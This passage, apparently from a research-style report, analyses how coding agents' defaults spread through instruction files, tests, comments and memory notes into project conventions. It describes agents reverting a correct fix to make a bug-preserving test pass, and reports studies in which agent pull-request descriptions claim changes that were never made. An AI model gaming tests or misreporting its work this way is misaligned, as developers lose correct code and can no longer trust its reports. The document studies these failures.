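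| What the later agent assumes about "return lists bare" | Probability of finding the rule if the team wants bare lists | Probability of finding it if the team wants wrapped lists | Resulting probability that the team wants bare lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The command wrote it | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| Half of teams run the command, and people write the file in the other half | 65% | 50.5% | 65% |
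| A person wrote it | 30% | 1% | 98% |

An agent that wrongly assumes a person wrote the rule becomes almost certain of something it has no new evidence for. The middle row is close to the first because the command always writes the rule and people seldom do. Even if only half of teams use the command, most rules of this kind come from it.

### Who writes the files in popular projects

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) is a census of instruction files in 22,854 GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars and recent activity, in thirteen programming languages. In October 2026, 26.3% of them had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 projects with the most stars.

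Zarzycki treated the two files in a project as one set of instructions, because one often just points to the other. The median set had 818 words. Zarzycki then looked for signs of where the text came from:

| Sign | Share of instruction sets |
| --- | --- |
| Text or headings typical of an initialisation command | 15.8% |
| A block that a tool inserts | 1.6% |
| A paragraph that also appears in the files of at least two other owners | 3.4% |
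| A first commit with an agent's marker | 17.7% |
| Any sign of reuse or generation in the text, or a first commit with an agent's marker | 33.1% |
| A later commit with an agent's marker | 36.4% |
| Any later commit | 81.8% |

These figures don't show that people wrote the other two-thirds. Claude Code's command leaves a recognisable opening line, but Codex's leaves only a set of headings and other tools leave nothing. Commit markers are just as patchy. The figures may also count files that people wrote, because a developer may have kept the generated opening line and rewritten everything under it. Zarzycki warns that the signs do not establish who wrote a file.

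The 81.8% is also limited reassurance, because it counts any later change to the file, even a single corrected command, and an agent or a tool may have made that change. Files with signs of an initialisation command had later changes about as often as the others (82.4% and 81.7%). Developers evidently don't all generate a file and then forget it, but the figures don't measure whether anyone reconsidered a particular rule.

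Claude models sorted the contents into descriptions, references (such as lists of commands) and rules. On average, rules made up 52.6% of a project's statements and descriptions 29.8%. The files gave no reason for 74.0% of directives, which include permissions and suggestions as well as rules. Only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of their directives. A missing reason is weak evidence that an agent wrote the rule, because people also leave reasons out, but without a reason a later agent lacks the best clue to whether anyone wanted the rule.

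Readers can't always tell a description from a rule either. Zarzycki labelled 60 statements by hand. Leaving out references, he agreed with the models on which were descriptions and which were rules in 82–83% of cases. He explains that a single line in these files often describes, refers and instructs at once. So even if the agent at the invented company had written "existing lists are bare", a later agent might have taken it as an instruction, especially under a heading such as "Conventions".

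### Whether the files help agents finish tasks

A few unwanted rules might be acceptable if generated files made agents much better at their work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using four combinations of agent and model from Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen. It used 300 tasks from a standard benchmark of popular Python projects, none of which had an instruction file from its developers, and 138 tasks from a new benchmark, built for the study, of 12 less popular projects that did. Each agent tried the tasks without an instruction file and with one it had generated using its maker's recommended command. On the new benchmark, it also tried them with the developers' file. An attempt counted as a success if it passed hidden tests.

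| Benchmark | Instruction file | Average share of tasks solved | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular projects | None | 48.8% | |
| Popular projects | Generated | 48.3% | +20% |
| Less popular projects | None | 59.6% | |
| Less popular projects | Generated | 57.8% | +23% |
| Less popular projects | Developers' own | 62.0% | Up to +19% |

The success rate was slightly lower with generated files and slightly higher with developers' files than with no file, but neither difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.21 for developers' files). The success rate was about four percentage points higher with developers' files than with generated ones, a significant difference (p = 0.038).

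The files changed how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python projects, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the repository, which probably explains much of the extra cost.

Generated files seem to have helped so little because they mostly repeated what was already in the repository. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the documentation after an agent had written the file, generated files raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than files written by developers. This repetition also limits what a generated file can reveal about what people want. If an agent writes a rule about bare lists because it found two in the code, the rule gives a later agent that has read the same code no new evidence.

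A smaller study, Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found that instruction files had no measurable effect on success. Khatri ran Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three Python projects, though Claude Code did only 15 of them. The agents had no instruction file, the project's full AGENTS.md, or a set of topic pages to consult when needed. Across 288 runs, Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% and 56.9%. With so few tasks, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. Khatri's analysis of near-misses is perhaps more useful. The agents failed because they connected parts of the code incorrectly or chose the wrong design, and an instruction file could hardly have given them the skill they lacked.

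*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' AGENTS.md files saved time. Codex redid 124 small merged pull requests from 10 projects, with and without the project's file. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99 (28.64% less), and the median text output was 16.58% lower.

This is hard to reconcile with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured, including with files written by developers. The studies used different tasks and files, and Lulla and colleagues kept only projects whose files described the project's structure and conventions. The effect may also depend on the instructions in a file. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that file loaded, Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per run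 instead of 3.67 and finished sooner. That result covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed it after the fact, but it is a plausible example of a file helping because it contained something the agent would otherwise have learned slowly.

### Why passing tests doesn't mean doing what the team wants

None of these studies can show whether instruction files lead agents to write what a team wants. For example, an agent at the invented company could return either a bare list or a wrapped one and still pass any test that only checks for the right tasks.

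Gloaguen and colleagues made their tests tolerant in this way. They told the model that wrote the tests to avoid making them depend on incidental choices, such as names and messages, unless the task specified them. They then removed overly specific checks by hand in 25 of the 138 tasks. One test had required a program to reject a certain input with a particular error message, and the edited version required only the rejection. This is fair to the agents, since nobody had told them the wording. But a team may care about the wording, and the edited test can't detect whether an instruction file helped the agent get it right.

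The researchers also had a model rewrite every task as a detailed description, because many of the original requests were too vague to test. The new descriptions specified many things that an agent would normally work out from existing code or an instruction file.

Khatri kept the original pull request's description and tests, which may well depend on the original author's choices. An agent that passes such a test has matched what the project merged, but nobody may have considered that choice before merging it. Lulla and colleagues didn't test correctness, and they point out that time and text length don't show whether a change is correct or matches the developers' intent.

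Researchers could test this directly by asking developers what they want on a set of open details before any agent starts, then comparing how often agents make those choices with no file, a generated file and a file the developers wrote. A rule that nobody wanted would lower the generated file's score in this test, but it usually doesn't in existing studies.

### Whether writing an assumption down helps people correct it

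The best argument for generated files is that they make hidden assumptions visible. Before the command ran, the bare format existed only as a few characters in two source files, and a reviewer had missed it once. Now it is a plain English sentence in the instruction file. A developer who prefers wrapped lists can see it and change it in less than a minute, and that edit would guide every later agent.

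If someone does read the file, the rules they leave in are evidence of what the team wants. If a reader who would remove an unwanted rule 80% of the time leaves in "return lists bare", the probability that the team wants bare lists rises from 59% to 88%, even though an agent wrote the line. If the reader would remove an unwanted rule only 5% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%.

Osmani, in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, suggests that the lower figure may be closer to normal. He describes an almost universal ritual in which developers run the command, skim the result, think it looks reasonable and commit it. He gives no counts, and "almost universal" is hard to reconcile with the census, in which only 15.8% of instruction sets showed signs of an initialisation command. But the census misses many generated files, and people are likely to skim 818 words of mostly correct information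 about their own project.

Careful readers may also leave the rule alone. To a developer who didn't run the command, "return lists bare" looks like a colleague's decision, and most people would not overrule it without asking. A more tentative line, such as "both existing lists are bare, but nobody has confirmed this as a rule", would make it clear to people and agents that the question is open.

Claude Code's command has an optional version that explores the code, asks follow-up questions to fill gaps, and shows the developer a proposal before it writes any files. This could work well, because if it asked whether new lists should be bare or wrapped, someone at the company would be choosing the format for the first time. But developers have to turn this version on themselves, and an agent that finds two matching lists may not treat their format as a gap.

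Supporters of instruction files also argue that agents do worse without them. The Agentic AI Foundation, describing work at the software company Vstorm, says that agents without a shared briefing apply patterns the team stopped using months ago. A person who knows about the change can prevent this by adding one line to the file. A generated file might make the problem worse, because a scan of the repository will find the old pattern wherever nobody has replaced it, possibly more often than the new one.

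### Outdated rules and people's edits

A rule can also stay in the file after the preference behind it has changed. Suppose the invented company changes its code in the spring to wrap all its lists but forgets to update the instruction file. An agent that adds a list in the summer will find wrapped lists in the code and an instruction to return lists bare. Going by Zhu and colleagues' results, it will probably follow the instruction.

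Anthropic recommends reviewing instruction files periodically and offers a command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, that asks Claude to look for conflicting or outdated instructions, including references to files that no longer exist. Claude proposes edits and changes nothing until the developer agrees. An audit like this might catch the company's outdated rule in the summer. It would have had much less evidence of a problem a year earlier, when the rule and the code agreed because the agent had derived one from the other.

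Tools can undo people's corrections. According to a Next.js commit message shown on SemanticDiff, `next dev` now rewrites its block in AGENTS.md if the text differs from the current version, so a developer who corrects a sentence inside the block will lose the correction. This does little harm when the block only points to documentation, and `next dev` does not change anything outside the block.

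Some edits are better evidence than others that a person read the rest of the file. Someone who corrects the test command and leaves forty other lines alone may have read all of them, or may have opened the file only because that command had failed. Someone who rewrites several rules in the same part of the file is more likely to have read the rules in between.

The most informative rules are those an agent could not have learned by scanning the repository. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting instruction files to such rules, because agents can find the rest themselves. These rules are also better evidence of what people want. If the invented company's file contained the line "wrap new lists in 'data', but leave tasks and projects bare until the old app is gone", a later agent could be fairly sure that it came from a person, since every list in the code contradicts it.

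## Tests, comments and notes left by earlier agents

A rule that contradicts the code probably came from a person. Tests, comments and notes seldom contradict the code, because agents usually write them alongside it or soon afterwards. They can still look like statements of what the team wants, since a test gives the result the code should produce, a comment may give a reason, and a hand-off note may list the project's conventions. Whether that result, reason or list is evidence of intent depends on where the agent got it.

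### Where a test's expected value comes from

A typical test runs some code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. The author can work out that value from a requirement without looking at the code, or run the code and write down whatever it returns.

Tests of the second kind are useful because they catch accidental changes to the code's behaviour. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) uses the term "hardening" for tests that protect code against future changes. But such tests only record what the code did when they were written. If the first agent at the invented company had tested its tasks list by copying the service's response, the test would have required a bare list whichever format the team wanted, so a later agent's estimate that the team wants bare lists would stay at 59%.

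The same thing can happen with a plain mistake. Suppose the company adds 20% tax to its invoices, and its contracts require rounding the tax to the nearest cent. The tax on a $9.99 subscription is 199.8 cents, which rounds to 200, so the customer should pay $11.99. An agent writes this function, which works in cents:

```
def total_with_tax(cents):
    return cents + cents * 20 // 100
```

In Python, `//` divides and rounds down, so the tax comes out as 199 cents and the total as 1,198.

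1. A developer asks a second agent to add tests for the invoice code. The agent runs the function on 999, gets 1198, and writes `assert total_with_tax(999) == 1198`. The test passes.
2. Months later, a developer asks a third agent to support another tax rate. The agent rewrites the calculation and rounds the tax correctly. The total is now 1,199, so the test fails.
3. The agent assumes that its rewrite broke something. It puts `//` back, the tests pass, and its closing message reports that it kept the existing rounding.

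The third agent had the calculation right until it read the test. The error now also looks deliberate, because a test requires it. If the second agent had worked from the contract, it would have written 1199, and the test would have exposed the error on the first day.

The third agent could also have changed the expected value to 1199, which would have been correct here. But a failing test doesn't show whether the code or the test is wrong, so an agent that edits tests whenever they fail would also overwrite the ones a person wrote from the contract.

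### How often models write tests that protect a bug

Some earlier test-writing tools were prone to treating bugs as correct behavior because they were designed to produce passing tests. In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) ran tools such as CoverUp on buggy code that people had written. A test that exposes a bug fails, so the tools could reject it and keep one that matched the buggy behavior.

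Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured the problem in 11 models. They took buggy and fixed versions of 318 methods (named pieces of code) from 17 Java projects. They asked the models to write tests and ran every test on both versions. A test asserts the bug if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and it exposes the bug if it fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one.

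| What the model worked from | Tests that assert the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| The buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| The buggy code, with an instruction to look for bugs first | 3.85% | 3.06% |
| A description that a model wrote after looking for bugs, without the code | 1.91% | 4.98% |

The 3.84% looks small mainly because buggy code gives the right answer for most inputs. On average, a model working from the buggy code wrote at least one test that asserted the bug for 62 of the 318 methods, and at least one that exposed the bug for only 45. A test that asserts a bug fails when somebody fixes the bug, and a later agent that sees the failure might put the bug back.

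Models that reason before answering did worse. Of the tests they wrote from buggy code, 4.61% expected the buggy behavior, compared with 2.94% for the other models. Perhaps models that are better at working out what code does are more likely to write tests that match its bugs.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the newest ones. Other studies of newer agents measure something different:

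- *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changes to real projects. Depending on the model and harness, they wrote tests that passed on the new code and failed on the old in 66% to 78% of tasks. This measure treats the new code as correct, so a test that recorded a new bug could count as a success.
- *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) evaluated tests partly by putting historical bugs back into the code and checking whether the tests caught them. A test can do well on this and still have copied its expected value from the code.
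- *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes agents' test suites that could pass while keeping assertions that preserved an implementation error.

Giving the model a requirement helps, but only to a limited extent. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models' tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models received inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour.

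### Agents add tests more than they revise them

Agents also seem to leave more of these records than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that had traces of an agent with 95,759 that had none, all from 391 Java projects. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds of adding tests were 1.50 to 1.58 times as high when an agent took part. The odds of modifying existing tests were 0.70 to 0.76 times as high, and the odds of deleting them were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high. The study didn't examine where the tests' expected values came from.

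When agents do revise tests, they mostly react to failures. For *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode 314 past code changes from 10 Java projects and asked them to find and update the affected tests. The agents were worst at finding tests that still passed but didn't properly check the new behaviour, with an average F1 score of about 36%. One such test removed line breaks before comparing text, so it still passed after a code change moved the line breaks. An outdated expectation can therefore survive many rounds of agent work as long as it never causes a failure.

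A test that records a person's decision can also disappear. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), when models produced new test suites after edits that left a program's behaviour unchanged, they discarded an average of 10.9 existing tests and wrote 11.8 new ones. If a discarded test came from the contract, its replacement may record only what the code does now.

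### Comments, commit messages and pull-request descriptions

A description of a change makes two kinds of claim, about what changed and about why. The first kind is easier to check.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They scored each pull request on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the file types it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. By this score, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot.

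The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description listed changes that the agent hadn't made. The description left out significant changes in another 22.0% and had placeholder or generic text in 18.8%.

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others, which left a serious mismatch in 115 of the 18,397 merged pull requests (0.6%). The true figure could be higher, because the score detected only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, although about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms. The study had no human-written pull requests for comparison. Still, a later agent can probably rely on most merged descriptions for a rough account of what changed.

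The score can't measure whether a stated reason is true. Suppose the first agent's description had said "Returns a bare list to keep responses simple." That matches the code, but the agent returned a bare list by default and wrote the description after finishing the code. If it had wrapped the list, it could just as easily have written "Wraps the list so that we can add paging later." People make up reasons afterwards too, but a colleague who was in the meeting may remember the real one.

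When a model infers an explanation from the code alone, it can present a mistake as a rule. One of the buggy methods in Zhao and colleagues' study put text into a web page without first escaping it (converting characters that a browser would treat as code). The fixed version escapes the text itself. A model's description of the buggy version said that the text "should be properly escaped", as if the method's caller were responsible for doing so. A later agent that read this description, left as a comment, would have no reason to suspect that the method was missing a step.

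This wasn't typical, because models often spotted the problem when asked to look for bugs before writing the description. With that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the correct behaviour for 62% of the methods and kept the bug for 15%. Qwen3-Coder-Plus described the correct behaviour for 47% and kept the bug for 21%. An agent that writes comments as part of a larger task may not look for bugs first.

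### Plans, hand-off notes and stored memories

Agents also write notes for later sessions, such as plans, summaries of unfinished work and reminders. Suppose the first agent at the invented company had left the note "Convention: lists are bare." Like a generated instruction file, the note would turn the agent's own default into a rule, and the next agent might read it before it read any code.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how stored work affects an agent's later work. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each of the three started with 100 to 180 stored examples. For every new task, the system put the most similar stored examples in the model's prompt. The researchers varied which finished tasks the system added to the store and measured the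 share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| What the system added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every finished task | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Tasks that a model judged good enough | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Tasks that passed a comparison with the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helped when the stored output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tended to repeat the error, which the system could then store as another example. To check this, the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones. The agent immediately did better than the one with uncorrected outputs, and when the system stored every task, the gap grew as the run went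 on.

Deleting stored examples that had led to poor results also helped, but only when the results were judged reliably. Deletion raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.33% to 67.67% when results were checked against the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.67% to 53.08% when a model judged them.

A team can't filter out the bare list this way, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. The list works and the tests pass, so even a strict quality check would keep the note.

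Deleting the note might not be enough either. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes a stored error that affects later behaviour from one that influences a newly written memory. If the second agent followed the note and then wrote "the projects list also follows the bare-list convention", the claim would remain after the original note was deleted.

### Whether a model's own errors lead to more errors

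Text from an agent's earlier turns can also affect its work within a single session. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving a model a list of words, each with a number, then naming one word per turn and asking the model to keep a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

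The model was less accurate when the history contained more errors. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct answers, but they too got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. Asking models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. Removing the earlier turns reduced it.

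The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Many current coding agents use models that reason, so the effect may not occur in them. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of 2026. Xiong and colleagues' results may not apply to current agents either, because most of their experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an older model that doesn't reason before answering.

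But reasoning probably helped here because the model could work out each answer from the list of numbers and ignore its earlier answers. It can't work out a team's preferred format this way, so it has to look at earlier work. Current agents still copied insecure code in Sun and colleagues' experiments, although they could often identify the vulnerability when asked. The reasoning models in Zhao and colleagues' study also had the code in front of them, but they wrote assertions that matched its bugs more often than the other models did.

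### What would make each of these evidence of a human decision

What a test is based on matters more than who wrote it. In *BackendForge* (2026), an agent wrote tests from a written specification before any implementation existed, and a second agent rejected tests that guessed at behaviour the specification didn't cover. These tests can't have copied the code's mistakes, and they are as good evidence of intent as the specification. *CodeMeepo* (2026) adds a safeguard for later work. It finalises its acceptance tests before agents start moving a program to new code, and tells the agents not to edit them. At the invented company, this would have stopped an agent from changing 1199 to 1198.

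Other records need a similar link to something outside the code:

| Record | Says little about what the team wants | Evidence of a person's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Expects 1198, the function's own output | Expects 1199 and cites the clause in the contract |
| Comment | "Bare for simplicity" | "Bare until the old app is gone, see issue 212", where a developer asked for this |
| Commit message or pull-request description | "Follows common practice" | "The request asked for a bare list", with the request attached |
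| Plan | The agent proposed a bare list and nobody replied | A developer changed "wrapped" to "bare" before the work began |
| Hand-off note or memory | "Convention: lists are bare" | The developer's own words, with the date and the lists they apply to |

Plans may be the easiest place to get such evidence. A plan is much shorter than the finished change, and a developer who reads it can choose the format before any code depends on it.

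An agent can also get a citation wrong or make one up, just as some descriptions claim changes that aren't in the code. A later agent that finds "see issue 212" should open the issue and check that a person asked there for the bare list.

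## How an agent's choice becomes a project convention

An agent that finds no issue, request or contract behind an existing choice will often copy it anyway. This can develop into a convention loop, in which later agents copy an earlier agent's choice and each copy strengthens the precedent. At the invented company, the first agent's default became a precedent once a reviewer merged it, and the second agent copied it. A third agent would have a stronger precedent to follow, because it would find two matching files instead of one.

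Experiments support the main steps separately. Zhu and colleagues showed that agents share defaults and copy uniform code. They also found that putting an option in more of the task files did not make agents less likely to use it in any of the 24 combinations of agent and detail. Sun and colleagues found that when agents were told to follow the existing style, five insecure neighbouring applications did more harm to security than one did.

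Sun and colleagues describe the same loop for insecure code, and note that a person can start it too. If a developer without security expertise merges a flawed function, later agents may use it as a template, so even the most capable agents could end up following the least careful contributor's code. But Sun and colleagues tested only one step of the loop, and supplied the existing code themselves.

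An agent can also copy its own mistake. In an example from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, an agent changed how a program splits its input into lines, and the change failed hidden tests. The agent then reused the faulty logic in its next task and failed that too, but it succeeded at the same task when it started from the developers' code.

### Other reasons why files agree

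Agents working in ten separate projects, with nothing to copy, would probably all return bare lists because they share a default. Ten matching lists therefore don't prove that a convention loop produced them.

In ordinary consistency, the copied choice may have come from a person, such as a developer who chose bare lists because an old app couldn't read anything else. In a convention loop, later authors spread a choice that no person made, though the code can look identical in both cases.

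When a team standardises deliberately, it picks a format, writes it down and converts the existing lists. New lists then match because of the rule, and an agent that had read the rule would follow it without seeing the other lists.

A useful test is to ask what would have happened if the first list had been wrapped. In a convention loop, later lists would probably be wrapped too, but they would still be bare if the agents were only using their shared default. If the team had a rule requiring bare lists, somebody should have corrected the first one.

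By this test, the invented company's second bare list may not be a copy. Copying would become visible if the company switched to a newer model that wrapped its lists by default. In a service with ten bare lists, that model would probably still write an eleventh bare list, because agents nearly always follow uniform code over their own defaults. The project would then keep the default of a model that nobody there still uses.

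### Whether a choice gains or loses ground as the code grows

The adoption figures from Zhu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what happens to a choice as agents add more code. For five of the six details, the researchers changed the task files to use an option that agents don't choose by default. Across these five, agents used that option in 0% of runs when none of the three task files used it, 16% when one did, 44% when two did and 96% when all three did.

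Suppose a project has 30 similar files, 20 of which use the non-default option, and agents increase the number of files to 60 and then to 120. Agents followed a two-thirds majority only 44% of the time, so about 13 of the first 30 new files would use the option, and its share would fall from 67% to 55%. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives an adoption rate of 34% at that share. About 21 of the next 60 files would then use the option, bringing the total to 54 of 120, or 45%. If each new file instead copied an existing one at random, the share would stay at about 67%.

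The sixth detail was how to find a priority's label. The researchers changed the files to use a lookup table, which is the agents' default, and agents used it in 0%, 45%, 72% and 100% of runs. If 20 of the 30 files had chains of if-else conditions instead, the share of chains would fall more slowly, to 61% and then 56%.

Mixed code therefore drifts towards the default on average, while uniform code changes little. When all three task files used a non-default option, agents departed from it in 4% of runs, all involving the wrapper. When the project files used the same option too, agents followed it in 299 of 300 runs. When uniform code used the default, no agent departed from it in 300 runs.

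These projections are new calculations based on the study's figures and don't appear in the study. They extrapolate results from three files to 120. Each step in those trials changed both how many files held the examples and which ones did, and location alone sometimes decided what agents copied. The calculation keeps adoption fixed while agents write each batch of files, and updating it after every file would give 52% and 38% instead of 55% and 45%. The researchers had also told the agents to follow existing conventions.

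The average hides large differences between the details. The same calculation for each one gives these shares:

| Non-default option | Share at the start | After one doubling | After two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDs as text | 67% | 74% | 80% |
| Errors passed to a central handler | 67% | 68% | 70% |
| Field names like `projectId` | 67% | 63% | 59% |
| Chains of if-else conditions | 67% | 61% | 56% |
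| Responses wrapped in "data" | 67% | 37% | 19% |
| Names like `is_completed` | 67% | 34% | 17% |

ID format behaves most like a convention loop, because whichever format has a clear lead increases its share. Text IDs become more common when they start in two-thirds of the files, but would fall from 33% to 28% if they started in one-third.

The share of wrapped responses falls quickly even when they start as a clear majority. If the invented company had wrapped 20 of its 30 lists and left the rest bare, most new lists would probably be bare. An agent that found this repository years later might conclude that the team had moved away from wrapped lists, when it had never finished converting the old ones.

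### A product that agents built from an empty repository

OpenAI has described this kind of copying in one of its own products. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports on a team that wrote no code by hand. Codex made the first commit in late August 2025, using a small set of existing templates, and wrote the first AGENTS.md file. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. By then, three engineers, later seven, had directed Codex through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product.

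People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and the team gradually handed almost all review to agents. Lopopolo says Codex copied patterns already in the repository, "even uneven or suboptimal ones", and that over time this inevitably led to drift. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up by hand, but they couldn't keep up as the code grew.

The team then wrote "golden principles" into the repository. Under one, agents should use shared packages instead of writing small helper functions, so that important rules stay in one place. Under another, they should check data where it enters the program, or use a library that defines its structure, instead of guessing what it looks like. Background Codex tasks regularly look for code that breaks the principles, update a quality grade for each part of the product and open pull requests with fixes. According to Lopopolo, people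 can review most of these pull requests in under a minute. The team aims to catch a bad pattern within a day instead of letting it spread for weeks.

The team also uses custom linters, programs that check code against fixed rules about things like naming, file size and which parts of the program may depend on which others. Codex wrote the linters, and their error messages add instructions for fixing the problem directly to the agent's context.

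The team requires Codex to check incoming data but deliberately doesn't specify how. Lopopolo mentions that the model seems to favor a library called Zod. A later agent that found Zod throughout the code could reasonably use it for consistency, but it would be wrong to conclude that the team had required it.

Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a software engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, found the account interesting but had several reservations:

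- The measures all concern the internal quality of the code, and she missed an explanation of how the team verified that the product did what it should.
- OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.
- Without concrete examples, she found it hard to picture how some of the rules worked in practice.
- The team spent five months on its tools and rules, so other companies shouldn't expect quick results. Adding similar controls to an older, less uniform codebase might not be worth the effort.

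The first reservation is slightly too strong, because Lopopolo describes Codex running the app to reproduce bugs and check its fixes. But he doesn't report how often those checks caught a problem. He also doesn't report how much drift there was before or after the clean-up tasks began, so readers can't tell how well those tasks worked.

This is one company's report on its own product, built with a tool it sells. The admission that Codex copied poor patterns is probably more reliable than the claim that the team has the problem under control, because the admission makes the tool look worse. Lopopolo also acknowledges that the team doesn't know how well the design of a fully agent-written system will hold up over several years.

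### What slows or stops a loop

A person can interrupt a loop by changing the code, but a partial change may have little effect. In the trials by Zhu and colleagues, none of 60 runs followed a single wrapped task file, and only 4 of 60 followed two. So if a developer at the invented company wraps the tasks list and leaves the others for later, the next agent will probably write another bare list. Converting every list, or adding a written rule, would be much more effective.

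People change a lot of AI-written code after it merges, though mostly for other reasons. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines added to 182 open-source projects over about a year. By the end, 75.8% of the agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6% of the human ones. But the agents' lines were newer on average, and an analysis that accounted for time and project found no clear difference in how soon agent and human lines changed.

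Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Style or formatting changes affected agents' lines at only about half the rate of human lines, perhaps because agents tend to write tidily formatted code. A bare list that works isn't a bug, and an automatic formatter wouldn't change it, so neither bug fixes nor formatting changes are likely to remove it.

Agents also made nearly half of the changes to agents' lines in that study. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, found that people played a larger role. They followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects, and people made most of the changes to agents' lines by every count the researchers used. When an agent did change AI-written code, it was almost always the agent that had written it. That agent may well keep its original choice, so the number of edits alone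 is a poor measure of how much a convention gets corrected.

Linters are more dependable than occasional edits because they check every change, regardless of the nearby code. But they enforce whatever rule someone gives them. If a developer asks an agent to write a linter that matches the existing code, the agent may find ten bare lists and make bare lists a requirement. An agent that later wrapped a list would get an error message with instructions to unwrap it.

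Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, can remove old precedents. Agents don't seem to do enough of it unprompted. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models build small programs in stages. At every stage, a fresh session received new requirements and the code from the stage before, but not the earlier conversation. In 77% of the runs, complexity became more concentrated in a few complicated functions. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 replaced a standard way of reading command-line options with its own code, then repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. It never moved the repeated logic into a helper function, and the function that contained it grew from 38 lines to 240.

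The researchers compared this with the histories of 473 human-written Python projects and found that complexity became more concentrated in 53% of them. The comparison is rough because the human projects were mostly much larger and older. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid made the agents' code better from the start, but on average the code still got worse at about the same rate as without it. That fits OpenAI's decision to run clean-up tasks repeatedly instead of relying on instructions alone.

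Stronger models could help if they recognise a poor pattern and decline to copy it, but the evidence so far is mixed. In tests by Orlanski and colleagues, the average share of complexity in complicated functions fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the more recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra still copied insecure code, although they could often spot the flaw when they reviewed it.

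Better judgement would help even less with the bare list, because the list has no flaw to recognise. A very capable agent might still notice that nobody had recorded a decision and ask the team about it.

### Evidence from real projects over time

No published study seems to have tracked a single agent-introduced pattern through a real project, recording which later agents copied it and whether anyone objected. Existing studies measure related things.

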